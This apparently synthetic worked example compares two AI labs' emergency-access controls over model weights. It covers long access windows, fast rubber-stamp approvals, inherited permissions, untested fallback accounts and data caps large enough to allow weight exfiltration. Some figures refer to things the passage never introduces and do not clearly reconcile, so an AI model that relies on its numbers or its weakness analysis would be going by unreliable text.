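Lab A passes. Its longest opening lasted eight hours, for a numerical fault that took four engineers to find. In its last drill, the engineers took 42 minutes to restore the login server, against a target of 30, because a phone number was out of date. The lab corrected its phone list and repeated the drill the following week. The assessor might still ask about the five numerical faults, because one more in a quarter would put the lab over the limit, and a better checkpoint scanner might find some of them without anyone opening a machine.

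Lab B would probably pass an audit that looked only at procedure, because nobody has standing access, every opening has an approver, and the log is complete. But the 110 people who can open the path include 15 contractors and 65 engineers whose senior role inherited the permission without anyone deciding it should. Approvers take a median of 40 seconds to approve a request, and every opening lasts the full eight hours until it expires. If no openings overlapped, the path would be open 69% of the time. An engineer at B who wants to read weights only needs to type "debugging" as the reason, which her colleagues do about ten times a week.

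The infrastructure manager reviewed the other 166 openings and wants the jobs running again. B's managers also say the path needs no drill because staff use it every day. Daily use does test the approval system, but only while the login system is working. The sealed accounts for when the login system fails have gone untested for 14 months.

The data cap is also too high to protect B's model. At 1 megabit a second, B's sessions could together have sent about 670 gigabytes in the quarter, more than four times the 144 gigabytes that a capable thief might compress the model to. A's sessions could have sent 9 gigabytes at the same rate.

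B's best first step is to copy the fictional lab's fix and move the logs of stopped jobs to a separate server. If that removed nine-tenths of the debugging overrides, B would still have 68 overrides a quarter, or about 23 a month. That is more than four times the threshold, so B would also have to review the 55 that had nothing to do with debugging.
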